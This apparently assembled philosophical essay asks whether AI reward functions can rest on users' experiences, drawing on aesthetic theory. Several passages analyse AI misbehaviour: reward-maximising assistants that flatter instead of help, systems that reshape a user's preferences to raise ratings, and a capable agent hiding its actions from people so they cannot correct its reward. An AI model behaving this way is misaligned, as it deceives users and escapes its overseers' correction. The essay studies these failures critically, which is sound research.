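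Users' reactions measure some experiences well. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) mentions users who report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they are after exercise, or how much their head hurts. No one is better placed to know these things. A report of pleasure is much weaker evidence about the object that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Experience* (2023) observes that when someone enjoys an object, nobody disputes that it can please, but people often dispute whether it is beautiful. Likewise, the writer's 7 is good evidence that the comments pleased her but contestable evidence that they were good. A developer who equates the two will struggle to make sense of a writer who says she enjoyed the comments but they were wrong.

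Even if all of this is true, the conclusion may not follow, because ratings that are accurate for most replies but too high for replies that praise the user would still train the system to give praise.

In these cases, the defender answers by counting other people's experiences, experiences ten years away, and experiences that would have occurred only if a disk had failed. Each addition makes it easier to believe that experience is all that matters, but it also weakens the claim that the writer's rating measures that experience.

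### Experientialism about art

Philosophers of art have worked out a similar idea in detail. *Experientialism* holds that the value of certain experiences of an object determines its merit. The view has roots in the eighteenth century, when writers such as Francis Hutcheson and David Hume described beauty as a power to produce pleasure. Its most common form is still *hedonism*, which counts only the pleasure in those experiences.

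According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), the philosopher Monroe Beardsley initially defined an object's aesthetic value as the value it has because of its "capacity to provide aesthetic gratification". He then noticed that people sometimes undervalue a work and sometimes overvalue it, but his definition allows only for undervaluing. Suppose a novel can give a reader at most 8 units of gratification. A distracted reader who gets 3 has undervalued it. But nobody can overvalue it by getting 9, because a novel that gives someone 9 has the capacity to give 9.

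To remedy this, Beardsley counted only the gratification that an object can provide "when correctly and completely experienced". A reader who mistakes the blunders in a clumsy thriller for deliberate irony might get 9 units of gratification from it. If a correct and complete reading provides at most 5, he has overvalued the thriller by 4. Later hedonists have kept some version of this *informed-experience condition*.

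The condition that the experience rest on an accurate understanding is hard to reconcile with the idea that we want pleasure. Take a reader who prefers *The Da Vinci Code* to *Middlemarch* because he misses the faults of one and the merits of the other. If pleasure gives him his reasons for reading, he has a reason to read *Middlemarch* more carefully, since he would enjoy it more, but not *The Da Vinci Code*, since he would enjoy it less. If he still wants to read *The Da Vinci Code* accurately, he seems to want something other than pleasure. The same is true of a writer who would rather find out that a compliment rested on a misreading, even though she will then stop enjoying it.

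Pleasure also seems the wrong measure for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which is meant to horrify. Some hedonists reply that readers take a higher-order pleasure that depends on their horror. Others, such as Jerrold Levinson and Robert Stecker, allow unpleasant experiences to count in exceptional cases if they are valuable in themselves. An experience-based reward needs a similar allowance, because a writer can find a set of comments unpleasant to read and still be glad she read them.

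Experientialists about art often claim much less than the four-step argument requires. The philosopher Alan Goldman holds that an artwork's aesthetic value lies only in the experience of it, which engages perception, thought, imagination and emotion together. According to class notes on Goldman's *The Experiential Account of Aesthetic Value*, he explicitly does not extend this to all value. He takes Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give people any experience they liked, to show that we value what we actually do and accomplish, and would choose our messy lives over a pleasant illusion. He also separates a work's value as art from its price, its historical importance and the lessons people take from it. By the same reasoning, a diagnosis might be valuable almost entirely as a diagnosis and only slightly as something to read.

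One objection to experientialism is much weaker when applied to an assistant's output. R. A. Sharpe compared valuing artworks solely for the experiences they provide to valuing people that way, which fails to respect them. Goldman replied that we make a fetish of artworks if we think they require the respect we owe to persons. Even if this reply fails for a Rembrandt, it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a set of comments by caring only about their effect on the reader.

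### Which experiences count

Experientialism about art is a theory of what makes artworks good, and applying it to reward functions is a further step. A developer can do so in at least four ways. We can compare them using a case in which the assistant can send the writer one of two replies. The first praises the novel warmly but misreads its ending as hopeful, when she meant it to be bleak. The second explains why the middle third drags and points out a continuity error, which is that her narrator is younger in chapter nine than in chapter two.

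**Momentary pleasure.** If only the pleasure the writer feels as she reads counts, the praise is probably better. This version is close to Beardsley's simple formula and has the same problem, because it implies that she can never enjoy a reply more than it deserves. Her pleasure is easy to measure, since the developer can ask her on the spot. But if a joke pleased her more than either reply, the joke would count as better feedback on her novel.

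**Reported satisfaction.** The developer could use the writer's own rating of her satisfaction. Her rating can reflect more than how the comments felt to read, so she may give the candid ones an 8 even though they stung. She may also rate them higher once she has fixed the middle third. But if her rating determines how good the comments are, rather than just providing evidence of it, then the same comments would become better if she became more polite.

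Applied to reward, Beardsley's condition counts only the writer's informed experience, which is the experience she would have if she took in the whole reply and understood it correctly. She would lose much of her pleasure in the praise once she saw that it was based on a misreading of her ending. She might value the candid comments more as she checked them against the draft. She may not have this informed experience when she first reads the reply, so the developer has to estimate it, perhaps by asking her again after she has reread the chapters or by asking experienced editors.

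The developer also has to define a correct and complete experience of a reply. Understanding comments on a draft correctly seems to include knowing whether they are true. If so, requiring a correct and complete experience makes accuracy part of the standard, and critics will suspect that the justification is circular.

In *Let's be Liberal*, Peacocke (2020) sees no good reason to restrict the value of experience to pleasure. In her theory of aesthetic value, the experience need only be possible, so a landscape no one ever sees can still have aesthetic value. The experience must be correct and complete, as Beardsley required, and it must be of the object's sensory features. Only its *distinctive* value counts, meaning value that comes only, or with particular intensity, from experiencing the object and not from some other representation of it. For example, reading a detailed description of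 an apple pie may be pleasant, but eating the pie is much more so.

Within these limits, Peacocke accepts any kind of value, including the value of an experience's effects. A film about grief may make its viewers more empathic, and this adds to its aesthetic value even if none of them watched it for that reason. The 420-foot Spring Temple Buddha in Henan may make visitors feel uncomfortably small, but the feeling can lead them to reflect on their place in the universe. Anselm Kiefer's painting *Seraphim*, made partly with burnt materials, offers little or no pleasure. Peacocke thinks it is valuable because the dismay it causes helps viewers understand the horror of Nazi ideology. A hedonist would have to say the painting has no aesthetic value.

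Two of Peacocke's conditions fit comments on a draft badly. The writer cares far more about what the comments mean than about their sensory features. She would also learn as much from a friend telling her "the narrator's age is wrong in chapter nine" as from the original comment, so reading the original has little distinctive value. A developer would have to drop both conditions and keep the idea that the consequences of an experience count. Reading the candid comments would then count as very valuable, because it teaches the writer something about pace that she can use in her next novel.

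Even this version requires the benefit to come about through the user's experience. If the assistant corrects the narrator's age in the manuscript without telling the writer, the novel improves just as much, but not because of anything the writer experienced. The working backup script is a similar case. A developer who wants to reward such results for their own sake is no longer justifying the reward by the user's experience alone.

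### Proposals to reward users' reactions

Researchers may have practical reasons to learn a reward from users' reactions, even if they don't believe that experience is all that matters. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft presented IGL-P, a method that learns a personalised reward from the way people interact with a system such as a recommender. It allows for feedback whose meaning depends on the context, as when one person clicks out of interest and another out of annoyance. They argued that the method scales, while the alternatives can require handcrafted rewards or expensive user studies.

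Silver and Sutton make a more ambitious proposal. They want AI systems to learn from the effects of their own actions, which is the "experience" in their title. They object to what they call human *prejudgement*, where an expert judges an output before anyone has seen its consequences, as InstructGPT's labellers did. They argue that an agent trained on such judgements cannot discover better strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor. A user's report can also be grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted to someone who ate it.

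By this test, the writer's 7 is grounded as a report of how the comments felt to read, but it is a prejudgement of whether they will improve the novel, because she has not revised anything yet. The test also creates a problem for a developer who accepts the informed-experience condition. An experienced editor may be more likely than the writer to understand the comments correctly, but the editor's opinion is the kind of expert prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

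Silver and Sutton suggest combining measured outcomes with user feedback. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Her reports of how satisfied she is would help adjust which signals the network selects and how it combines them. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it.

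For the writer, who wants to finish her novel, the network might begin by rewarding the number of words she writes. The assistant urges her to write fast, so she writes 3,000 words a day and deletes most of them a week later. She rates her satisfaction at 2 out of 10. The network then gives less weight to words written and more to words kept, and the assistant's advice changes.

This has the same form as the search for an optimal reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto described, with the user's satisfaction as the measure of success. Silver and Sutton defend this arrangement on the practical ground that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of autonomous learning. They do not argue that satisfaction makes an output good. Some of the rewards they suggest, such as one based on carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming, do not measure anyone's experience. A developer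 using their scheme therefore still needs a reason to treat satisfaction as the final measure of success. For example, a runner may be delighted with a training plan that is slowly ruining her knees, and until they start to hurt, her reports will lead the system to keep using the wrong signals.

Silver and Sutton also see a benefit for safety. If an agent were maximising paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

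A reply from AI safety research agrees that agents will come to learn mainly from experience but rejects this reassurance. Suppose the network can put any weight on each of 100 measured signals. User feedback then selects one reward function from a very large set. If a highly capable agent would behave dangerously under every reward function in the set, a better way of selecting one does not help. An agent that maximised a user's fitness scores, for example, might force him to exercise. Correction by trial and error also works only if the agent does not plan around it. A capable agent could foresee that people would change its reward if they saw signs of concern, and could hide what it was doing. In a small example, the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid avoided the user so that it could keep collecting rocks.

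The reply concedes that developers could correct the systems of 2025 by adjusting their rewards. It bases its prediction about far more capable agents on examples of rewards that would go wrong and on the fact that no one knows of a reward that would not. This puts the burden of proof on Silver and Sutton but does not prove that their scheme must fail. The versions of the experience view also differ in how they judge an agent with a hidden plan. A deceived user may be entirely satisfied. If only her reported satisfaction counts, the deception is not a fault in the agent as long as she never finds out. Under the informed-experience condition, it is a fault if she would be dismayed to learn the truth.

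## The circularity problem

Experientialists hold that a painting is good because of the experience it offers, which raises the question of what makes the experience good. The philosophers Michael Watkins and James Shelley argued in 2012 that experientialists can answer in two ways and that both fail. If the experience is good because it is an experience of that painting, the explanation seems circular. If it is good because of something else, such as how it feels, then a drug that caused the same feeling would be as good as the painting. This second difficulty is the substitutability problem, which is separate from circularity.

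*A sensible experientialism?* (Grant 2022) gives the fullest answer to the dilemma. Grant calls himself "allergic to experientialism" but defends it because he thinks its critics have not yet refuted its best version.

### The circle, step by step

For a painting, the circle looks like this:

1. The painting is valuable because the experience of it is valuable.
2. The experience is valuable because it is an experience of this painting.
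3. Being an experience of this painting makes it valuable because the painting is valuable.
4. So the painting gets its value from the experience, and the experience gets its value from the painting.

Watkins and Shelley were writing about art, but their argument carries over to a reward based on experience:

1. The comments on the novel are good, and deserve a high reward, because the writer's experience of reading them is good.
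2. Her experience is good because it is an experience of these comments.
3. Being an experience of these comments makes it good because the comments are good.
4. So the comments are good because they are good.

A developer has a motive to accept the second step. She wants to say that pleasure in the comments counts for more than pleasure in a joke, and the obvious reason is that only the comments are good feedback.

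The third step is easier to resist, because Watkins and Shelley offer it only as the natural explanation. A father may treasure looking at his son's first drawing, however bad it is, because his son made it. Similarly, the writer might value some comments because they came from an old teacher. But on that basis, the teacher's careless comments would be as valuable as his careful ones, and a developer needs to tell an assistant's good comments from its bad ones.

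If nothing blocks the third step, the account leaves the reward undetermined. Let M be the merit of the comments and E the value of the experience. If all we know is that M and E are equal and that each determines the other, then M = E = 2 fits as well as M = E = 9.

### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether the things are pious because the gods love them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version of this question about beauty to Augustine, who wrote around 390. Hedonists say that things have aesthetic value because they please us, while their opponents say that the value explains the pleasure. *Art, Pleasure, and Value* states the hedonist view that art "is good because it is enjoyed", rather than admired because it is good.

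Are an AI assistant's outputs good because they please users, or do they please users because they are good? We can't tell which from user ratings. Suppose a developer finds that users give comments that catch real mistakes an average rating of 8, and comments that miss them a 5. She might take this as support for rewarding pleasure, but an opponent of hedonism would have predicted the same ratings. Opponents agree that good things tend to please, but think hedonists have trouble explaining why.

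A developer can easily give both answers to Socrates's question by accident. She might say that a comment pleased the writer because it caught a real mistake, and then that catching the mistake was good only because it pleased the writer.

Grant thinks the question is too crudely stated. Hardly anyone denies that a work which gives people a valuable experience is valuable partly for that reason, so accepting this does not make someone an experientialist. Experientialists and their critics disagree about a particular kind of value, such as being good *as art*. There may be no circle once we specify which kind of value each "because" refers to.

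### Grant's way out

Grant separates two properties. A thing has *artistic merit* if it is good art, meaning that it is a good painting, poem or novel to some extent. It has *final value* if it is good in itself. These cannot be the same property, because pleasure, freedom and virtue plausibly have final value and none of them is good art. He then puts the explanation in this order:

features of the work → final value of the work → final value of the experience → artistic merit of the work

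If a novel is perceptive and beautiful, those qualities make it good in itself. It is therefore also good in itself to read the novel with understanding and appreciate what is good about it. Because reading it this way is good, the novel has merit as a novel. This explanation of artistic merit is not circular, because it starts from the novel's perceptiveness and beauty and does not assume that the novel has artistic merit.

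The link from the work to the experience rests on Grant's general claim that a life is richer for experiencing and appreciating what is good in itself, whether or not it is art. His example is a parent who sees that her children are happy and healthy and is not too busy to be moved by it. Her experience is good because the children's happiness is good.

Grant uses "appreciation" to mean responding to something as it deserves, for the right reasons, which is not always enjoyable. Picasso's *Guernica* deserves shock, and a shocked viewer may be appreciating it properly. Grant therefore restricts the theory further. An experience adds to a work's merit only through the value it has *as appreciation of the work's final value*, and any extra value it has from being pleasant does not count. Some people love the film *The Room* because it is so incompetent, but their fun does not make it a good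 film. He calls this view *appreciative experientialism*.

A critic can argue that reading a good novel is worthwhile partly because the novel is good. The account would then be circular again, since artistic merit would help explain the value of the experience, and the experience is supposed to explain artistic merit.

Grant has two replies. He can deny the critic's claim, because a novel's individual merits, such as beauty and insight, are different from its overall merit as art. Sunsets can be beautiful and scientific theories imaginative, and appreciating them is good even though neither is art. So beauty seems able to make an experience good without first making anything good art.

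Grant can also accept the critic's claim but limit its effect. Suppose reading the novel is worth 8, of which 6 comes from appreciating its beauty and insight and 2 from its being good art. Grant can say that only the 6 determines how good the novel is as art. The 2 then depends on the novel's artistic merit but doesn't contribute to it.

This seems to meet the charge of circularity, at least as Watkins and Shelley stated it. But if the novel is already good in itself because it is perceptive, the last link may be unnecessary, since its merit as a novel may not depend on the value of an experience. Grant's best argument for the link is that people make art to be experienced, and we can generally tell what makes a thing good of its kind from what we make that kind of thing for, as with knives and cutting. He admits that this falls short of proof. How good a vaccine is depends on how well it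 produces immunity, not on the value of being immune to that disease. Similarly, a frightening film might be good because it frightens people effectively, whatever the value of being frightened.

### Whether the experience still justifies the reward

A developer could apply Grant's order of explanation to the assistant's comments on the novel. The comments are valuable because the assistant read the draft closely and noticed that the middle third drags. Their value makes the writer's appreciation of them valuable, which gives them merit as comments.

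The borrowed account handles flattery well. Praise that misreads the ending does not deserve the writer's delight, so her delight is not appreciation and adds nothing to the merit of the reply. The same is true of comments so absurd that she reads them aloud to her friends and rates them 10 because they are funny. If the candid comments hurt her, that does not count against them.

But the first link is weaker than it is for art. Grant claims that appreciating what is good *in itself* is good in itself. A perceptive reading of a draft may have some value of this kind, as an imaginative theory does. A comment about the narrator's age is valuable mostly because it lets the writer fix the mistake. Appreciating the correction may be pleasant, but it is much less obvious that it enriches her life the way seeing her children happy does. A developer who relied on Grant's principle would have to treat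 a useful correction as having little merit, or find another principle to cover useful things.

The argument from purpose also gives a different result for an assistant's comments than for novels. People write novels to be read, and plausibly a novel fulfills its purpose when someone reads it. An assistant also writes comments to be read, but the writer reads them in order to revise. If we judge comments by their purpose, we should look at the revised chapters rather than the experience of reading the comments.

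Suppose the developer overcomes both difficulties. Her candid comments have a final value of 6 and the praise has 1, and the value of appreciating each is proportional to its final value. Their merits are then 6 and 1, the same ranking she had before considering anyone's experience. She could have based the reward on the comments' accuracy and insight without appealing to experience. Grant himself notes that a work's degree of merit corresponds to the degree of final value its merits give it.

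He answers the suspicion that the experience explains nothing by distinguishing two jobs a theory of merit may do, identifying which features are merits and explaining why they are. He concedes that his theory does the first job incompletely. A bad novelist who is a gifted mathematician could put an elegant geometrical proof in a chapter. Appreciating the proof might make the book more worthwhile to read without making it a better novel. The theory could still be right about why real merits are merits.

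This defence is reasonable for a theory of art, but a developer has to decide which outputs the reward function scores higher. If the experience only explains why accuracy and insight matter, she needs another way to identify them.

Grant's theory also doesn't require anyone to have the experience. Watkins and Shelley imagined that Leonardo finished a masterpiece with a stroke of paint that emitted a deadly ray, which killed him and would kill anyone else before they saw the painting. Grant says the painting can still have merit, because appreciating it *would* be valuable if someone could. By the same reasoning, comments that the writer deletes unread may be excellent. Her rating, however, records an experience she did have, which may have involved no appreciation.

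Grant avoids the circularity by accepting that a work has some value that doesn't come from experiencing it. He anticipates the objection that this is not experientialism, and replies that experientialism was only ever a theory of artistic or aesthetic value, not of all the value in a work. That reply is fair for art, but a developer who wants to justify a reward by the user's experience alone needs the claim Grant gives up, that all the value comes from the experience. If the experience is worth having only when the comments are already good, it may add a reason to reward them, but it cannot be the only reason.

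### Better novels and informed readers

A hedonist who rejects Grant's solution can try to block the circle with the informed-experience condition, which counts only experiences based on a correct and complete grasp of the object. But an argument by the philosopher Susan Wolf, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that this condition brings the circle back.

Wolf notes that most people apparently like *The Da Vinci Code* better than *Middlemarch*, presumably because it gives them more pleasure. If pleasure determined how good a novel is, *The Da Vinci Code* would be better, and she thinks it plainly isn't. Hedonists reply that a fully informed reader would get more pleasure from *Middlemarch*. Wolf asks why. The likely answer is that such a reader would notice its superior structure, finer prose, subtler characters and more penetrating insights. But noticing all this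 sounds very much like noticing that *Middlemarch* is the better novel. If being informed includes knowing which novel is better, the hedonist has used the novels' value to pick out the readers whose pleasure is supposed to explain that value.

The experientialist can answer that the informed reader only needs to know about the features. She understands the structure, the prose and the characters, and her pleasure in them is what makes them merits. A developer can say the same about the comments. The writer is informed if she knows, for example, that the narrator's age changes between chapters, as one comment points out. She can know this without first deciding that the comment is good. A comment may also be true without being good, such as one that tells her the draft has 412 pages, which is no use to her.

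This avoids the circle in the definition. Critics will find it odd that a reader could grasp every feature that makes a novel good without grasping that it is good, and the Stanford entry says that hedonists need to argue for this. In the assistant's case, the difficulty is sharper if a writer understands everything about the two replies, including that the flattering one misread her ending, and still prefers it. If only informed experience counts, the flattering reply is better for her. A developer who says that she is responding badly to what she knows is relying on a standard that doesn't come from her experience.

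The usual way to deal with readers like her is to appeal to ideal judges, an idea from Hume. Van der Berg explains in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* that, on a common hedonist reading, these are imaginary critics whose tastes would bring them the greatest possible aesthetic pleasure, and their joint verdict settles what is beautiful. Some experientialists also count painful experiences, as long as the judges value them. This raises the question of why those experiences are worth valuing. Van der Berg observes that "because the judges value them" will satisfy only someone who already believes that the judges value the right things.

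A developer's panel of expert editors raises the same question. In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, King distinguishes descriptive from normative ideal observers and argues that normative theories do better but have problems of their own. A descriptive account of the editors might require 20 years in publishing and two complete readings of the draft. The developer can check these requirements without deciding which comments are good, but editors could meet them and still judge poorly. A normative account might require editors to respond to comments as the comments deserve. This excludes poor judges, but only by assuming a prior standard of what comments deserve.

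Separating the judges' verdict from the value of their experience may help. McGorrigan (2015), in *Objective Aesthetic Values in Art*, holds that an ideal critic detects a work's aesthetic value rather than creating it by her verdict. The work has this value because it is disposed to give such critics valuable experiences. Applied to comments, this would mean that an editor who approves of them has found that they would give a suitable reader a worthwhile experience, and her approval isn't what makes them good. McGorrigan defends a revised version of Hume's theory against the charge of vicious circularity. But he ties the value of the experience to pleasure in thoughts and imaginings appropriate to the work, so a developer who adopted his account would have to say which thoughts about the comments are appropriate.

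### A circle in the evidence

A developer could settle what makes an output good and still argue in a circle when she tries to show that her training worked.

Suppose she decides that good comments are accurate and trains a reward model to score accuracy. By accident, the reward model also gives extra points to any comment that opens with praise. After training, the assistant's average score rises from 5 to 8. She uses the same reward model to compare the old and new comments, and it scores the new ones higher nine times out of ten. She concludes that the comments have become more accurate.

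The higher scores do not support the claim that the assistant's comments have improved, because they would also have risen if the assistant had merely learned to open with praise. Asking the assistant would be no better if its training taught it to share the reward model's preferences.

She can break this circle with evidence that does not depend on the model. For instance, she could plant 20 continuity errors in a manuscript and count how many the assistant finds before and after training. If it finds 9 both times, the higher scores came from something other than better detection of these errors. This kind of test would not help with the conceptual circle, because a test needs a standard and the standard is what is in question.

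### A circle in the causes

A system can also change the person whose reactions determine its reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this. In their model, an action can change not only the state of the world but also θ, which stands for the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. If we let the person score every step by the preferences she has at that moment, the system maximises

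R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

where θ₀, θ₁ and so on are her successive states. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are implicitly using it.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. The total is 0 after two and 100 after three. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to keep showing them.

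The writer could go through something similar. Suppose that at first she gives candid comments 7 a week and praise 3. A week of praise changes her taste, so that she now gives praise 9 and candid comments 4, and a week of candid comments changes it back. Over n weeks, candid comments earn 7n. Praise earns 3 in the first week and 9 in each later one, for a total of 9n − 6. After two weeks candour is ahead by 14 to 12, after three they are level at 21, and after four praise leads by 30 to 28. The totals for ten weeks depend on which of her tastes does the scoring:

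| Tastes that score all ten weeks | Only candid comments | Only praise |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | 70 | 30 |
| Those she has each week | 70 | 84 |
| Those she has at the end | 70 | 90 |

An assistant that maximises her weekly ratings over ten weeks will therefore choose praise. It gets high ratings because she likes praise, and she likes praise because of what the assistant did to get high ratings. Unlike the conceptual circle, this loop contains no logical error, since each cause comes before its effect. Her ratings in the tenth week may be sincere, but they are a poor defence of the assistant because it produced the taste they reflect.

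Shortening the horizon, meaning the number of steps the system plans for, would prevent this in the writer's case but not in general. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which pleases a user immediately but erodes her trust later, so a system would choose it with a short horizon and avoid it with a long one. If the writer scores everything by her tastes at the end, even a one-week horizon favours praise, by 9 to 7. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between this scoring and the usual way of training language models, in which people compare responses after reading them and may already have been influenced by them.

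Scoring by the writer's original tastes seems safer and gives the better result in her case, but it would also hold her to those tastes if she outgrew them for good reasons. If the developer first asked for her preferences after ten weeks of praise, the assistant would be rewarded for leading her back to praise whenever she drifted away from it. Retraining on fresh ratings might not help, because she would ask for more praise. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so a system that served his original wish would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

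They compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, including these, and find that every one either permits influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious. The most careful rule allows only behaviour that the person would think at least as good as the system doing nothing, by *all* the preferences she might come to have. Suppose a week without comments is worth 6 to the writer whatever her tastes. By her original tastes, candid comments are worth 7 and praise is worth 3, so the rule forbids praise. By the tastes that praise gives her, candid comments are worth only 4, so the rule forbids them too. No mixture of the two is worth at least 6 by both sets of tastes, so the rule leaves the assistant silent.

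We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change of taste is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose the assistant gives the writer demanding exercises in style instead of praise. She finds the first week tedious and gives it a 3, then discovers how much she is learning and gives every later week a 9. The totals are the same as when the assistant praised her, but most people would call this an education.

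To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to say why the taste for hard exercises is an improvement and the taste for praise is not. She will probably answer that the exercises are good for a writer's work and empty praise isn't. If she also holds that exercises and praise are good only because of how writers experience them, her argument is again circular in the way Watkins and Shelley described.

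## The substitutability problem

A developer can avoid the circularity by saying that an experience is good because of how it feels, no matter what it is an experience of. But if only the feeling counts, anything that produces the same feeling is just as good, and flattery may produce it more reliably than help does.

### The separable experience

Suppose a pill gives exactly the experience of looking at a great painting. If the painting is valuable only as a means to that experience, the pill seems to have the same value. The philosopher Malcolm Budd called this the *heresy of the separable experience*, because it treats the experience as something one could have without the painting. Budd himself explains aesthetic value by experience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who share this approach anticipated the objection.

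Critics often complain that the theory turns art into a mere means. The philosopher Nick Stang argued that this need not be a drawback unless we could also exchange artworks for more convenient means to similar or better experiences. Van der Berg illustrates the worry about exchange with a virtual-reality headset. If the headset gave us the same experience as a museum visit, we would have the same aesthetic reasons to put it on as to go to the museum.

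Comments on a novelist's draft are a means of improving it, and she would happily exchange one set for another that helped as much. The developer's justification is a problem when it allows an exchange that she would refuse if she knew about it.

### Same experience, same reward

The argument about the pill carries over to reward functions. Let o be an output, X(o) the user's experience of it, and v a rule that says how valuable an experience is. If experience alone justifies the reward, then

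R(o) = v(X(o)).

It follows that, for any two outputs A and B,

if X(A) = X(B), then R(A) = R(B).

Whatever v is, the output affects the reward only by affecting the user's experience. This holds whether the developer counts pleasure, satisfaction or some mixture of the two, and whether X(o) covers only the minute of reading or also the months of rewriting. Two replies that differ in accuracy, or in what they do to other people, get the same reward if the user never experiences the difference.

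Some of these ties are welcome, because a tie is a problem only if the outputs differ in a way that matters. Peacocke compares Kehinde Wiley's portrait of Barack Obama with its counterpart in a world that had one fewer dinosaur. The counterpart would strictly be a different object, because a different history came before it, but viewers could have the same kind of experience of it. She sees nothing wrong with saying that the two portraits have the same aesthetic value. Similarly, if two computers send the writer the same comments word for word, a reward function should give both the same score.

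Flattery and help differ in how reliably they earn high ratings. Suppose the assistant can either try to help with a draft or flatter the writer. Its attempts to help succeed 60% of the time. Writers rate the reply 8 when it succeeds and 3 when it fails, so the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0. They always rate flattery 8. An optimiser that maximises the average rating will choose flattery.

A more capable assistant would still not earn higher ratings by trying to help than by flattering. If attempts to help succeed with probability p, their average rating is 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p, which is 7.5 at a success rate of 90% and 7.95 at 99%. Help matches flattery's rating of 8 only if it never fails.

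It is also a problem when help and flattery earn the same reward. An assistant that can tell in advance which drafts it can improve could help those writers and flatter the rest, and every writer would give it an 8. An assistant that flatters everyone would also average 8. The reward gives no reason to prefer one to the other, although the first gives real help to 60% of the writers and the second to none.

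Now suppose the developer scores each reply by the rating an informed user would give. Informed writers give flattery a 2, and their ratings of real help stay the same.

| Policy | Average of actual ratings | Average of informed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Always try to help | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Always flatter | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Help where it will work, otherwise flatter | 8.0 | 5.6 |

The order reverses, and trying to help is now the best of the three policies. This requires the developer to use the informed rating for every reply. If she instead relies on users to see through flattery and a fraction d of them do, flattery averages 8 − 6d, which is above 6.0 as long as d is less than one third. Even if 30% of users saw through it, flattery would average 6.2 and the optimiser would still choose it.

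Researchers have observed flattery in models trained on human ratings, so a developer can't dismiss it the way one can dismiss the pill, which nobody has made and perhaps nobody ever will. Optimisation also favours whatever scores highest, so it may well produce substitutes that the developer never thought of. Such substitutes differ from a change of reward signal that leaves the behaviour the same, because they change what the user receives.

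### What an informed user would have to know

The reversal depends on the 2, which depends on what an informed writer knows. Peacocke deliberately leaves open what "correct" and "complete" mean in her theory. She suggests that an experience might have to be attentive, informed, charitable or disinterested, or that the requirements might vary with the kind of object.

Several of these suggestions do little against flattery. The writer can read a compliment attentively three times and enjoy it each time. Reading charitably makes the problem worse, because she will give a vague compliment the benefit of the doubt. Disinterest would help, but she can hardly be disinterested about her own novel, and hers is the experience the developer was going to use to justify the reward.

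Suppose the developer instead tells the writer one more fact at a time and asks her to rate the praise again. Her ratings might go like this:

| What the writer knows | Her rating of the praise |
|---|---|
| Only the text of the reply | 8 |
| The reply calls her bleak ending hopeful | 7 |
| The assistant praises every draft in much the same words | 4 |
| Candid comments would have shown her why the middle third drags | 2 |

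Real help averages 6.0, so the praise still scores higher after she discovers the misreading. It scores lower only once she learns that everyone gets the same compliments. Reading the reply more carefully would not have revealed this, because it is about how the assistant treats other people. Her rating drops to 2 only if she also knows what the assistant could have told her instead. An informed user therefore needs to know much more than what the reply says and whether it is true.

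The developer can't just require the writer to know everything. Suppose the writer learns that the company behind the assistant once sacked her brother, and she then gives excellent comments a 1. What she learned is true and changed her experience, but it has nothing to do with the quality of the comments. The developer has to choose which facts are relevant, and that requires some idea of what comments are for. With that idea, the developer can again score the replies directly, without asking about anyone's experience.

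### Replies that appeal to the object

Most philosophers who trace aesthetic value to experience deny that the pill could give anyone the experience of the painting. Budd, Jerrold Levinson and several others hold that an experience's object is part of what makes it that experience. As a rough comparison, separate photographs of identical twins may look exactly alike, but each is a photograph of only one twin. Similarly, someone who swallows the pill may have an experience that feels like seeing *The Starry Night*, but it isn't an experience of van Gogh's canvas. Stang calls artworks "essential constituents" of the valuable experiences they offer.

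If this is right, reading flattery is never the same experience as reading candid comments, because the texts are different. X(A) and X(B) are then never equal for different texts, and the formula never forces a tie in the way described above. But different experiences can still be equally valuable, and that is enough for a tie:

if v(X(A)) = v(X(B)), then R(A) = R(B).

James Shelley raised this form of the objection in 2010. As Peacocke explains, Shelley separates the worry that something else could offer the same experience from the worry that something else could have the same value. The writer's experiences of flattery and of successful help differ in many ways, but if each is worth an 8, the reward is the same.

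A string quartet and a novel may be equally good, but nobody concludes that a concert hall could replace the quartet with the novel. Equal value seems harmless in art because audiences know which of the two they are getting and can want both. In training, however, only the score distinguishes a better reply from a worse one, so the optimiser does not favour help over flattery when both get an 8.

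The developer could add that an experience of candid comments is worth more *because* it is an experience of those comments. Shelley objects that this makes the justification circular again. But Van der Berg reports that Dominic Lopes, another opponent of hedonism, accepts this appeal to the object of the experience as an answer to the pill objection and criticizes hedonism on other grounds.

Grant has a different answer, which works even if the pill can reproduce the valuable feature of the experience. He proposes that an experience can give merit only to its *intentional object*, which is what the experience is of. When a drug makes someone hallucinate *The Starry Night*, the drug causes her experience but is not its object, so it gets no merit. The hallucinated painting might have as much merit as the real one, but Grant finds nothing absurd in that, because a person could hallucinate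 *The Starry Night* itself. Peacocke similarly argues that merely causing a valuable experience is not enough. Her condition about sensory features already excludes the drug, since no one who takes it is enjoying its colour or smell.

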